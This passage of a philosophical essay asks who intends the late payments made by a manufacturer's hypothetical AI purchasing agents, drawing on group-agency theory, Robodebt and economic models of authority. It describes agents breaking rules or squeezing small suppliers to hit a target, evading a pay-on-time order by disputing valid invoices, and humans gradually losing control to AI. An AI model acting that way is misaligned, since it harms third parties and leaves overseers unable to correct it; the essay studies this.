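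Spiegel's own account also has trouble with the late payments, because it explains collective behaviour in terms of what individual humans intend, and no person at the manufacturer intended to pay late, at least at first. She could say that nobody intended it, but that is the sceptic's answer and doesn't support the view that the planners intended it.

List and Pettit also argue that without group agents, nobody would be fully responsible for some serious harms. Spiegel replies that a useful practice of blaming firms doesn't prove that firms exist as agents. She seems to be right about intention. One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found very poor safety procedures throughout the company. That may be a good reason to hold the company responsible, but the fault was sloppiness, and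 a company can be sloppy without intending any harm.

### Too many agents

If the three conditions are enough for agency, too many things may count as agents. The purchasing office might qualify, since it has its own records, target and powers, and so might the ten AI agents taken as a team. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, argues that philosophers have neglected an earlier requirement. There must be a single system, distinct from its surroundings, before anyone can ascribe goals to it. An observer can't create such a system just by finding it useful to group things together.

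Lewis-Martin proposes that the processes in a group agent produce and sustain the group, which runs down if any of them stops. The group can still need things outside it, as a business needs customers. By this standard, the firm is a better candidate for a group agent than its purchasing office, which would soon stop working without the firm's money, orders and computer accounts. But many firms could lose a process or two and carry on, so a strict reading might exclude some of the corporations that Lewis-Martin wants to include.

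Even a genuine agent doesn't intend everything it regularly does. A firm that sends misspelled invoices every month doesn't intend the spelling mistakes, even if an outsider can reliably predict them. It would be different if the firm's procedures put the mistakes back after someone corrected them.

### New staff, old procedures

Lewis-Martin writes that nothing fundamental changed for Apple when Steve Jobs died, because Jobs had only served a function within its structure. This is an impression of one company, and people who think Jobs mattered more will disagree, but it illustrates what the view predicts. If the intention to pay late belongs to the manufacturer, the firm could replace all ten agents with another company's models, or with people, and the late payments should come back. They might stop for a few weeks while the replacements settled in, but then the firm would fall short of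 8% again and the replacements would make up the difference in the same way. If the firm instead kept its agents and stopped counting interest as a supply cost, the late payments should end.

Experiments with AI agents give this prediction mixed support. Shen and colleagues found an effect of organization, which fits the prediction, but Li and colleagues found differences between models, which count against it. A target and an accounting rule alone may not determine how a firm treats its suppliers. With more scrupulous agents, the manufacturer might have missed its target and reported the shortfall to the board.

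The prediction is more plausible after a year or two of late payment. By then the treasury may have given up part of its credit line, and finance may have written the 60 days into the next budget. New buyers, human or AI, would find 60 days already entered as the standard term for small suppliers. If they paid the gasket maker on time, the budget report would show them overspending, and someone would ask them to explain. In that case the agents may have intended the late payments first, but the firm would now intend them too.

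## The view that no one intends what the organization does

No director or manager had chosen late payment during its first months, and there was little evidence that the firm itself had. A sceptic concludes that no one intended it. The idea that an organization can do things no one intends is much older than AI and comes from people thinking about offices staffed by clerks.

### Offices without a ruler

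The German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922) as administration by trained officials who apply written rules. Each post has fixed duties and a place in a hierarchy, and the files belong to the office, so a new official can continue a case where the last one stopped. Weber thought bureaucracy worked better the more completely officials kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. A clerk who sends a tax demand needs no opinion of the taxpayer, and any other competent clerk would have sent the same demand.

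The clerk's own purposes therefore explain very little, which supports the sceptic's view. But Weber also held that someone who is not purely a bureaucrat, such as a minister or a monarch, has to supply the aims from the top. The older comparison of the state to a machine also left room for such a person. Kamenka (1989) notes in *Bureaucracy* that the comparison was popular where writers could use it to flatter the ruler as the operator who sets everything in motion. So Weber's account fits the view that the planners supply the intention at least as well as it fits the sceptic's.

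Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, called bureaucracy the rule of nobody. In her account, there is no operator either. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), she first wrote about bureaucracy as a way for European empires to govern colonies outside the law, and later feared that university-educated administrators would replace self-government in democracies.

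Arendt's argument that bureaucracy can be worse than rule by a person starts from a definition of tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself. A tyrant's subjects know who is refusing to answer to them, and they can petition or overthrow him. In a full bureaucracy, nobody is in a position to answer. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes her description of this in *On Violence* (1970) as "a tyranny without a tyrant", in which there is "nobody left with whom one can argue". Arendt thought this explained why student protesters of the time attacked "the system". The owner of the gasket company would face the same problem if everyone who answered the phone at the manufacturer truthfully said that they did not set payment dates.

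Whether anyone can answer for an act is a different question from whether anyone intended it. A manager could order the late payments and accept complaints only through a form, and the gasket maker would be no better able to find out whom to blame. Arendt did not accept the rule of nobody as an excuse for individuals. She wrote that a court can consider it only as one of the circumstances of the crime, in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book about the trial of an official who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. The sceptic needs a theory in which intentions are absent from the organization, and Arendt's theory is mainly about how hard it is to find the people who have them.

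### Decisions that build on decisions

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann came closer to providing one. In *Organization and Decision*, published in German in 2000, he argued that an organization consists of decisions, not people. By decisions he meant communications that present one option as chosen over others. The board's vote for an 8% cut is a decision in this sense, and so is a payment schedule.

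Decisions form an organization because later ones take earlier ones as their starting point. The head of purchasing planned how to reach the 8% figure without reopening the question of whether it was sensible. Any doubts the directors had about the figure disappeared at that point, because the next office received only the figure. Luhmann called this uncertainty absorption, a term he took from the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon.

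He placed people in the organization's environment. The organization needs them, as it needs electricity, but their thoughts are not part of it. A director's private worry about small suppliers has no effect on the firm's decisions until she voices it, and then the effect depends on how her colleagues interpret it and what goes into the minutes.

Finally, Luhmann treats a decision as a brief event that counts as a decision only because later communications refer back to it. Those communications also supply a decision-maker and a motive. Suppose an auditor writes that purchasing "decided on 60 days to conserve cash". There may never have been a meeting or a moment of choice, but from then on the firm has a decision with an author and a reason, and other departments can plan around it.

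If Luhmann is right, replacing the buyers with AI agents changes less than one might expect, because the buyers' minds were never part of the organization. An agent's payment schedule is a decision as long as the treasury and the accounts department build on it. The sociologist Elena Esposito, who works with Luhmann's theory, argues in *Artificial Communication* (2022) that algorithms can take part in communication without thinking. Uncertainty absorption may get worse, however. Liu observes that AI agents treat compressed summaries as authoritative, and that a memory entry can become a system's lasting version of the facts. If one purchasing agent recorded that small suppliers accept 60 days, the other nine could act on the entry without knowing that it was based on a single supplier who had not complained.

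Attribution changes more when an AI agent replaces a human buyer. Colleagues can name a human buyer who pays late, ask for reasons and remember the answer when a promotion comes up. If an agent pays late, they have to choose between blaming the manager on the organization chart, the software company and "the system". Blaming the system is an everyday way of expressing the sceptic's view that no one intended the late payment, and it would probably become more common as fewer people handled payments.

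Luhmann's theory can't establish that no one intended the late payments. He defined organizations in a way that excludes thoughts, so the absence of intentions inside them follows from his definition. If the head of purchasing wants the suppliers to wait, that is an intention even if the theory places it outside the organization. The theory is more useful for explaining how an outcome could come about without anyone wanting it, but it takes evidence to show whether real outcomes do come about that way.

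### Where the officials' discretion went

Public agencies had automated many of their decisions long before there were AI agents. In a 2002 article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced how this automation affected officials' discretion. They began with street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for the police officers, teachers and welfare workers who deal with the public directly. These officials apply general rules to particular people, which requires a good deal of their own judgment. For example, a grants officer might excuse a student who missed a deadline because she was in hospital.

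In a screen-level bureaucracy, the officer enters the student's details into a computer and gets a result that is hard to depart from. The officer may still learn about the hospital stay, but the form may have no box for it. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the case from the first data to the final decision. The remaining staff build, maintain or manage the system, or answer questions and complaints. Bovens and Zouridis took their examples from Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A speed camera and a vehicle register can produce a fine without an official looking at the case.

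By this stage, nobody has discretion over the individual student. The policy staff, lawyers and programmers who turn a statute into software have to settle points that the legislators left vague, such as whether illness excuses a missed deadline, and they settle them for all students at once. So the sequence partly undermines the sceptic's case, because these people made a general decision even though no one behind the counter intended the particular one.

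The purchasing office does not quite fit the last stage, because no designer wrote a rule about paying small suppliers late. The agents worked out for themselves which suppliers would tolerate late payment, much as a street-level official judges cases. Software now exercises the discretion over cases that such officials once had.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is probably the best-documented failure of a system-level bureaucracy. It used fixed rules and no AI agents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated who had established it and why. Direct evidence was so scarce that the commission had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other documents.

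The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt's software took the earnings that an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided them evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job and then lived on benefits until June. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of work, the software would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It would then calculate that she had been overpaid.

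Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the report's overview, describes how a compliance officer then examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

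Robodebt removed this check. Recipients got a letter and had to disprove the figures online, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or if they confirmed the annual total without knowing what it was for, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

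The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. By June 2026, after several class actions, the scheme had cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

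Parts of this history support the sceptic. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt in March 2015 had 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the committee usually worked from summaries and paid little attention to the attached documents. The proposal did not mention averaging, so most of the ministers who authorized the scheme did not know its central method. A later minister, Alan Tudge, believed that the Cabinet decision bound him to carry it out. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted the departments' assurances that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited his report as proof. Luhmann described a very similar process, in which each decision rests on an earlier one and the doubts are lost along the way.

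### Who knew

Some of the doubts disappeared because people removed them. Lawyers at the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The human services department, which was developing the scheme, found that year that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand. In January 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager there, deleted the references to averaging and to a change in the law from a draft briefing. The briefing the minister received did warn that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not.

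According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Royal Commission found that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet. It found that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, and Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, both knew the proposal was misleading, and that Campbell chose to stay silent. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. But the Royal Commission could not conclude that two other officials who had helped remove averaging from the proposal meant to mislead anyone.

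The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. It found that Withnell "knew and intended" that automatic averaging would be central to the scheme, and had told officials in the other department that it would not be used. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at social services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct, and accepted that Morrison had relied on his department's advice. It applied a statutory definition of corruption and noted that even serious maladministration often falls outside it.

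So at least one official intended the scheme's method, and others protected it after they had good reason to doubt that it was lawful. Robodebt therefore wasn't a case of an organization doing something that no one in it intended. The sceptic has a stronger case about the false debts themselves. Neither inquiry concluded that officials wanted people to pay money they did not owe, and the planners seem to have assumed that there were years of real overpayments to collect. The false debts look more like a side effect that officials could have foreseen, especially given the 95% figure. The scheme could issue a debt to the woman who lost her job in December without anyone looking at her file, so no one had to intend that particular debt.

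### Looking for an author

The main reply to the sceptic is that people often conclude that no one intended an outcome when they have not looked hard enough. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, the judge in a Robodebt class action, called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful. He added that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Anyone who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that no one had intended much of it. Finding out about Withnell and Wilson took a royal commission and then a second inquiry, which had thousands of documents and heard 39 witnesses over 35 days of private hearings.

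Even the lack of a person to phone was deliberate. The staff who set up the system left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. People inside the organization could also be argued with. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with what Taylor wrote.

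A follower of Luhmann could answer that the inquiries also attributed decisions after the event, and that they disagreed about four of the six people. But the inquiries were trying to establish what those people had known and meant at the time. If later attributions were the only facts, neither inquiry could have been wrong about Campbell, and calling her as a witness would have been pointless.

The second part of the reply is that rules have authors. This is convincing for Robodebt, where a single rule caused most of the harm and its backers had described it in writing. But someone who writes a rule does not intend everything that follows when other people's rules are added to it. The person in finance who counted saved interest as a lower supply cost may never have thought about suppliers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules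 and algorithms available to independent experts. Such experts would have found the averaging in Robodebt's rules, but they might find nothing wrong with the manufacturer's, because none of those rules mentions paying late.

An investigator at the manufacturer would therefore have to look for people who noticed what was happening. Somebody may have seen the unpaid invoices getting older and said nothing, or cut a warning from a report to the board. If the emails show no sign of this, the sceptic is right that none of the people intended what the firm did, at least in the first months. The investigator couldn't infer that someone understood the outcome from the principle that someone always should, which some writers on AI would give as a reason never to run such a system.

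The sceptic would still have to account for the AI agents, which kept small suppliers waiting because doing so met the target. Anyone who thinks software can have intentions, even in the modest functional sense, will say that there was an intention behind the late payments.

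## The view that direction passes to the AI agents and their makers

For months, the manufacturer's AI purchasing agents alone decided when to pay small suppliers, though any director could still order them to pay on time. On this view, control of the purchasing office has passed to the agents, and partly to the company that trained them, so the late payments express their intentions. Anyone who holds this view has to show both that control really moved and that whoever has control also has the intention.

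### Formal and real authority

Long before there were AI agents, economists explained how a person can keep the right to decide but lose control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their directors, whom the top executives may dominate. Those executives, in turn, often approve their divisions' projects without examining them.

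In their model, a superior hires a subordinate to find a project and carry it out. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical at the start. They differ in how much profit they would bring the superior and how much private benefit, such as easier work or a better career, they would bring the subordinate. At least one is so bad for each of them that neither would choose a project without knowing more. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise this probability by working harder.

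If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because it benefits her on average and a blind choice could be much worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

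Suppose the head of purchasing supervises a human buyer, with E = 0.6 and e = 0.5. An AI agent with e = 0.95 then replaces the buyer, and the head almost stops looking, so E falls to 0.1. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Human buyer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The head chooses | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The head approves the subordinate's choice | 0.20 | 0.855 |
| Nothing goes ahead | 0.20 | 0.045 |

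The head has the same formal authority in both columns, but the human buyer chooses a quarter of the projects that go ahead, while the AI agent chooses about nine-tenths of them.

The model also explains why the head would stop looking. Let B be the profit from the superior's favourite project and α the share of it that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. She gains (1 − αe)B by becoming informed. If α is 0.8, her gain is 0.6B with the human buyer and 0.24B with the AI agent. So she has less reason to look when her subordinate is more capable or has aims closer to hers. She will check an AI agent least if it usually does what she would have wanted. Aghion and Tirole add that superiors approve more without checking when they have many subordinates or little time, and ten fast AI agents could create both conditions.

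The model assumes that people learn either everything or nothing about the projects, and that the subordinate's favourite project benefits the superior on average. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant in which one project would cause the superior a loss. Even an uninformed superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence ruling out that project. The head of purchasing could likewise have demanded proof that every payment would meet its contract date, but only if the head had thought of late payment.

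The purchasing agents did not need approval to schedule payments. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without permission, and the superior can stop the project later. Stopping it causes some loss, so she intervenes only if the project is bad enough. If the manufacturer stopped the late payments, it would miss its 8% target, so a head who discovered them might leave them alone. But the head would then have adopted them, and the planners' side could claim the intention.

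### Keeping a person alert

In the original model, a superior has some reason not to interfere, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. People who work with software may be discouraged in the same way, though the software itself isn't. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A principal, such as a firm's owner, gives the final say to either an employee or an AI system. The AI finds the principal's favourite project with probability E, which now stands for the AI's capability. The employee has to make an effort to learn anything and may prefer a different project.

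If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. A better AI therefore gives the employee less reason to try, and the employee may "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest version of the model, the employee learns the projects' values with probability 1 − E, and the principal can expect EB + (1 − E)²αB. With α at 0.8 again, that is 0.8B without any AI but only 0.7B with an AI that succeeds half the time. The principal gains from the AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

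A principal may therefore do better to leave the final decision to the employee, who then has more reason to investigate, or to choose a less reliable AI than the best one available. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, so the employee works harder to avoid depending on them.

These results count against the idea that control inevitably drifts to machines, since a firm that foresees the drift can organize its work to prevent it. But the firm has to give up some of the AI's performance, and it has no reason to do so if the AI is nearly perfect. The model can't show whether people who approve AI agents' work really stop checking it; that would take experiments.

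The basic version of the model also favours the planners by assuming that an AI that finds anything picks the project the principal prefers. If real AI agents did that, they could have all the real authority and the board would still set the direction. Athey and colleagues drop the assumption for the antagonistic AI, which sometimes recommends a project that is worse for both the principal and the employee. They also recognize that it is hard to specify a principal's objectives for an AI.

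Another proposal is to limit how much an AI's recommendation counts. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's authority as a weight that the organization raises or lowers as it gets evidence about the AI's quality. The organization then acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process. If the AI proposes paying after 60 days, the other process proposes 30 and the AI's weight is a quarter, the firm pays after 37.5 days. This could help people keep authority, but it requires a second recommendation, and the manufacturer lost its obvious source of one when its last buyer left.

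### The provider's part in the choice

An AI agent's choices can differ from the board's partly because its provider trained it to prefer some kinds of action to others. The provider is the company that makes the underlying model and sells access to it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that this training limits which recommendations a client's managers can get. The "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after its provider has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. A client can write new instructions and change its workflow, but in Park's view this only moves the system within that range. The managers still make the final decision, but they choose from options the provider has already narrowed.

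Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. One option matched values that AI providers have published, and the other served an ordinary business aim such as profit. In one dilemma, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The firm can keep producing and monitor it, or halt production and find the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral terms, and 50 times under each of three pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals.

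The most informative comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, because they differ only in whether they received further training after initially learning from text. The version without further training favoured the provider-style option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and the version with it did so in 19. Park then counted how often pressure shifted the majority from that option to the other.

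| Model | Cases where pressure reversed the majority |
|---|---|
| Llama before further training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after further training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

Park calculates how much a model's answers must change before the majority switches, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A model that picks the provider-style option 90% of the time must move by at least 0.51 units, and one that picks it 99% of the time by at least 1.61, so more one-sided defaults are harder to reverse. In the trained Llama, at least one kind of pressure reversed the majority in two of the four dilemmas with the weakest defaults and in none of the nine with the strongest.

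In a second study, both versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight decisions, including one about cutting costs. After the further training, the share of rankings that put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The training changed which groups the model favoured but left its rankings about as lopsided as before.

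None of these groups were suppliers, but the dilemmas about harm to third parties come closest to the late payments. The two commercial models differed most on these dilemmas. Pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's majority choice in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku's in one of nine. With so few cases, this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that a manufacturer's choice of AI provider could determine how its agents treat small suppliers, even if nobody discussed suppliers when making that choice.

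Park's experiments don't show that real managers lose control in this way. No managers took part, the models were small, and they had to choose between two options, whereas a manager could have asked for a third. The pressure consisted of a few general sentences, so a detailed and well-argued instruction might have worked. Training also held much less firmly in Li and colleagues' simulated workplaces, where most models broke explicit rules to meet a target. An agent with a task to finish may behave quite differently from a model answering a question about what a firm should do.

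Managers may also welcome the provider's influence. Park suggests that firms could hand their most contested decisions to AI because its training has already ruled out some options, which spares them an internal argument. If the treasury and the purchasing office had fought over payment dates for years, both might accept whatever the agents did, and the provider would then have settled the dispute without knowing about it.

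The provider influenced the late payments without intending them. Its staff chose general values and had never heard of the gasket maker. The board came much closer to intending the late payments, since it had at least asked for savings. The provider's intentions are easier to see in what the agents refuse to do. If the agents refuse to forge an invoice because the provider trained them to be honest, they are doing what the provider intended, whatever the board wanted.

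The case would be different if the provider also lent money to small suppliers and had trained its models to delay payments so that more suppliers would need to borrow. People at the provider would then have planned the late payments, and the agents would be carrying out that plan inside another company. There is no sign of such a scheme at the manufacturer.

### Institutions that no longer need people

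The loss of control might go beyond single decisions. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, for example when those with economic power use it to gain political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible.

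The purchasing office shows how this could happen on a small scale. When a manufacturer needed ten buyers to squeeze its suppliers, it had to take some account of what they would put up with, because some might have objected, resigned or warned a supplier they liked. After the agents replaced the buyers, the firm no longer had to, even though no one had decided to take away the buyers' influence.

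*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners want, the people with formal power over firms and states should be able to keep it. They would own the capital that produced the income, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. On this argument, the more likely result is that a few people end up with far more power. The reply gives a rough personal estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also grants that the danger is greater if AI systems are slightly misaligned.

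However, people can lose control while keeping formal power. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but no one takes this as evidence of what the king wants. The comparison is imperfect because a board might not notice that its agents now decide what the firm does, whereas English kings lost much of their power through civil war and deposition, which they could hardly have missed.

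Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument, in which each loss of influence leads to more losses, leaves out the people who would resist. Small suppliers could refuse orders together, go to the newspapers or campaign for a law on payment dates. Such resistance would give the manufacturer a new reason to pay on time, though it would have to be strong enough to matter to a firm that no longer depended on many people's work.

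Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument only partly supports the view that direction passes to AI agents, because it doesn't require the agents to have goals that conflict with their instructions. A firm could stop serving people because its agents pursued its targets too faithfully, and then the direction would seem to come from the firm.

### From authority to intention

A thermostat controls when a boiler runs while the owner of the house is at work. She has the right to change the setting, but she leaves it alone because she doesn't know how warm the rooms are. Like an informed subordinate, the thermostat determines what happens nearly all day, but few people would say that it intends the house to be warm.

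So an agent's control over an outcome doesn't mean that its intentions produced it. Aghion and Tirole's model can't show that they did, because it assumes that the subordinate has preferences and proposes the project he likes best. That assumption is reasonable for a division manager who wants a promotion, but for an AI agent it is much of what this view has to prove.

The thermostat lacks most of what Bratman's account requires for an intention. It registers whether the room has reached the set temperature, but if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal. It can't look for another source of heat or drop a plan that would conflict with something else. The purchasing agents looked for another way when the new prices fell short, and they spared the large suppliers, which could have retaliated. In the modest functional sense, the agents' late payments come much closer to being intended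 than anything the thermostat does.

The agents' records could strengthen the case. If an agent noted in March that it would pay the gasket maker in May, and then turned down an early-payment discount because of that note, the plan was guiding its later choices. It would matter less that the plan was in a file rather than in the model, since people also keep to plans they have written down. If the agent instead worked out each payment afresh, as Sen Sharma and colleagues' coding model seemed to do with its goal, and happened to reach 60 days every time, there would be less reason to call the plan settled.

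An agent can intend a means without directing the office. A human buyer who thinks of a sharp practice to meet the boss's target intends the practice but has not taken over the firm. Direction would have passed to the agents only if they had an aim that did not depend on the board's order. They might, for instance, get around a new instruction to pay on time by disputing invoices they knew were correct. If they instead began paying on time and reported that the firm would miss its target, they would still be working for the board.

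The owner of the gasket company could learn something about the agents' aims by writing to them. If she threatened to stop deliveries, they would probably pay her at once, because a missing gasket would cost the firm more than it saved by paying late. If she wrote that she could not pay her workers, their response would depend on whether the firm's instructions or the provider's training had led them to consider her workers.

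## Whether AI agents can be members or only instruments

The AI purchasing agents may intend the late payments, in the modest functional sense, without the manufacturer intending them, because an organization doesn't automatically share the intentions of every agent it uses. A human buyer's decisions at work, however, can be the firm's own decisions. A member, here, is a participant whose judgments and actions help make up those of the group agent. An instrument is something the group uses to act but that isn't part of the group.

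Philosophers have not agreed on how to tell members from instruments. Shussett's 2024 encyclopedia entry, *Group Agency*, leaves open whether members must share the group's intention, feel responsible for helping the group or have fitting emotions about how it fares. A test based on feelings would probably exclude the AI buyers, but also a human buyer who cares nothing for the firm. Other tests look at a participant's powers, commitments, mind or reasons, and the AI buyers do better on some of these than on others.

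### The power to commit the firm

When one of the agents accepts a supplier's quotation, the firm has a contract. *AI Declaration*, a set of abstracts of philosophical work in progress, counts an AI system as a member if it occupies an "agential role", a position with the recognized power to create or change institutional facts that count as the group's decision or commitment. An institutional fact, such as this contract, a debt or a job title, exists only because people accept certain rules. The system doesn't need consciousness, knowledge or intentions, because what it does in the role can be equivalent to what a person did in it.

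The proposal is meant to avoid two odd results. Counting everything that helps a group function as a member would include the lifts and the franking machine. Requiring members to be conscious would leave a firm that has handed nearly all its work to software with almost no members.

The AI buyers pass this test easily when they make contracts. It is less clear that they pass when they pay late, because scheduling a payment for 60 days after the due date doesn't change what the firm owes or when it should have paid. If the agents had negotiated longer terms and the gasket maker had agreed, they would plainly have used a power to commit the firm. The late payment schedule might still count as the firm's decision if everyone at the firm treats it as settling when suppliers are paid.

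Vending machines are a problem for this test. When a machine takes a coin and drops a can of lemonade, it changes who owns the can, and the company can't demand it back, but few people would call the machine a member of the company. The natural fix is to require some discretion over which commitments to make, and the AI buyers have plenty. But because the test deliberately leaves out intentions, passing it shows that the agents' outputs can be acts of the firm without showing what the firm intended by them.

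### Joint commitment

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2022) imagines José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he carry on and to rebuke him for stopping, which a bystander doesn't obviously have. José also needs Marta's agreement to leave without fault, so just announcing that he is going home isn't enough. Gilbert explains this by saying that they have a joint commitment. Each has openly expressed readiness to pursue the goal together, and both know it. From then on they have to act, between them, as a single person with that goal would. They may privately want something else, and Marta might even be planning a quarrel to get out of the walk.

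On this account, the AI buyers don't have to want the 8% cut or merge their minds with anyone's. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) uses "plural subject" to mean only people who have jointly committed themselves, without implying a new centre of consciousness. The agents would, however, need to be able to take on a commitment and answer for it. An agent can reply that it will work towards 8%, and if the head of purchasing complains about a missed date, it may apologize and correct the schedule. Yao calls such exchanges a "functional illusion" of shared activity because current systems have no commitment behind the words. Even if developers made an agent respond to every complaint, it could still be unclear whether the agent owed anyone anything.

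José can also hold Marta to the walk, just as she can hold him to it. If the agents were parties to a joint commitment, they could likewise object when the head of purchasing dropped the target without consulting them. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, uses thought experiments to argue that people have reason to ascribe such entitlements even to robots that feel nothing. Most managers would find this strange, because they switch software off without thinking they owe it an explanation. This practice doesn't settle the matter, because Gilbert allows for understandings that let someone leave at will, as when two acquaintances walk up Fifth Avenue for as long as it suits them both. But it is hard to see what makes an agent a party if it never has the standing to demand anything.

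Gilbert describes another arrangement that fits the purchasing office better. Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he agrees, so his choice will commit them both. People can authorize a process in the same way, within limits they have all accepted. The manufacturer's staff could therefore commit themselves to whatever the purchasing software decides, and the software would then set their collective goal without being a party to the commitment. They could be collectively committed to paying late even though none of them had thought of it, but only if paying late fell within the limits. If the staff understood that the software could choose only payment dates the contracts allow, paying late fell outside them.

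### A mind of one's own

In *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela sets a harder test for membership. He describes a group agent as a structure of positions with tasks and rights, which can act once people fill the positions. The group has real effects, but its beliefs and wants are "extrinsic", meaning that its members attribute them to it. The members' own attitudes are intrinsic and depend on their biology. Tuomela compares people at work to actors. An actor who plays a jealous husband gets the jealousy from the script, but he couldn't play the part without a mind.

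The AI buyers fail this test because they are not alive, but the test rests on more than a preference for living things. If a group's attitudes exist because its members attribute them to it, somebody has to do the attributing. Something whose own attitudes existed only because others attributed them could not start this process, so a firm made up entirely of such things would have nobody to start it.

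This reasoning shows that at least some members need attitudes of their own, but not that only living things have them. On the functionalist view that List applies to both firms and AI systems, the purchasing agents have goals if they have states that function as goals. The state that Sen Sharma and colleagues found inside a coding model had some of the functions of a goal, and it existed whether or not anyone attributed a goal to the model. Tuomela could still deny that it was an intention. But his test also seems to prevent firms from being members of anything, because on his account a firm's attitudes are all extrinsic. Yet manufacturers join trade associations, and he would probably have to say that the real members are the people the manufacturers send.

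### Accepting the firm's goals as a reason

Tuomela also expects members to accept the group's ethos, its central goals and views, as their reason for doing their part. They needn't reflect on it, but they have to treat the goals as "ours". The 8% target functions as the AI buyers' reason for acting, since it is in their instructions and kept them searching when prices fell short.

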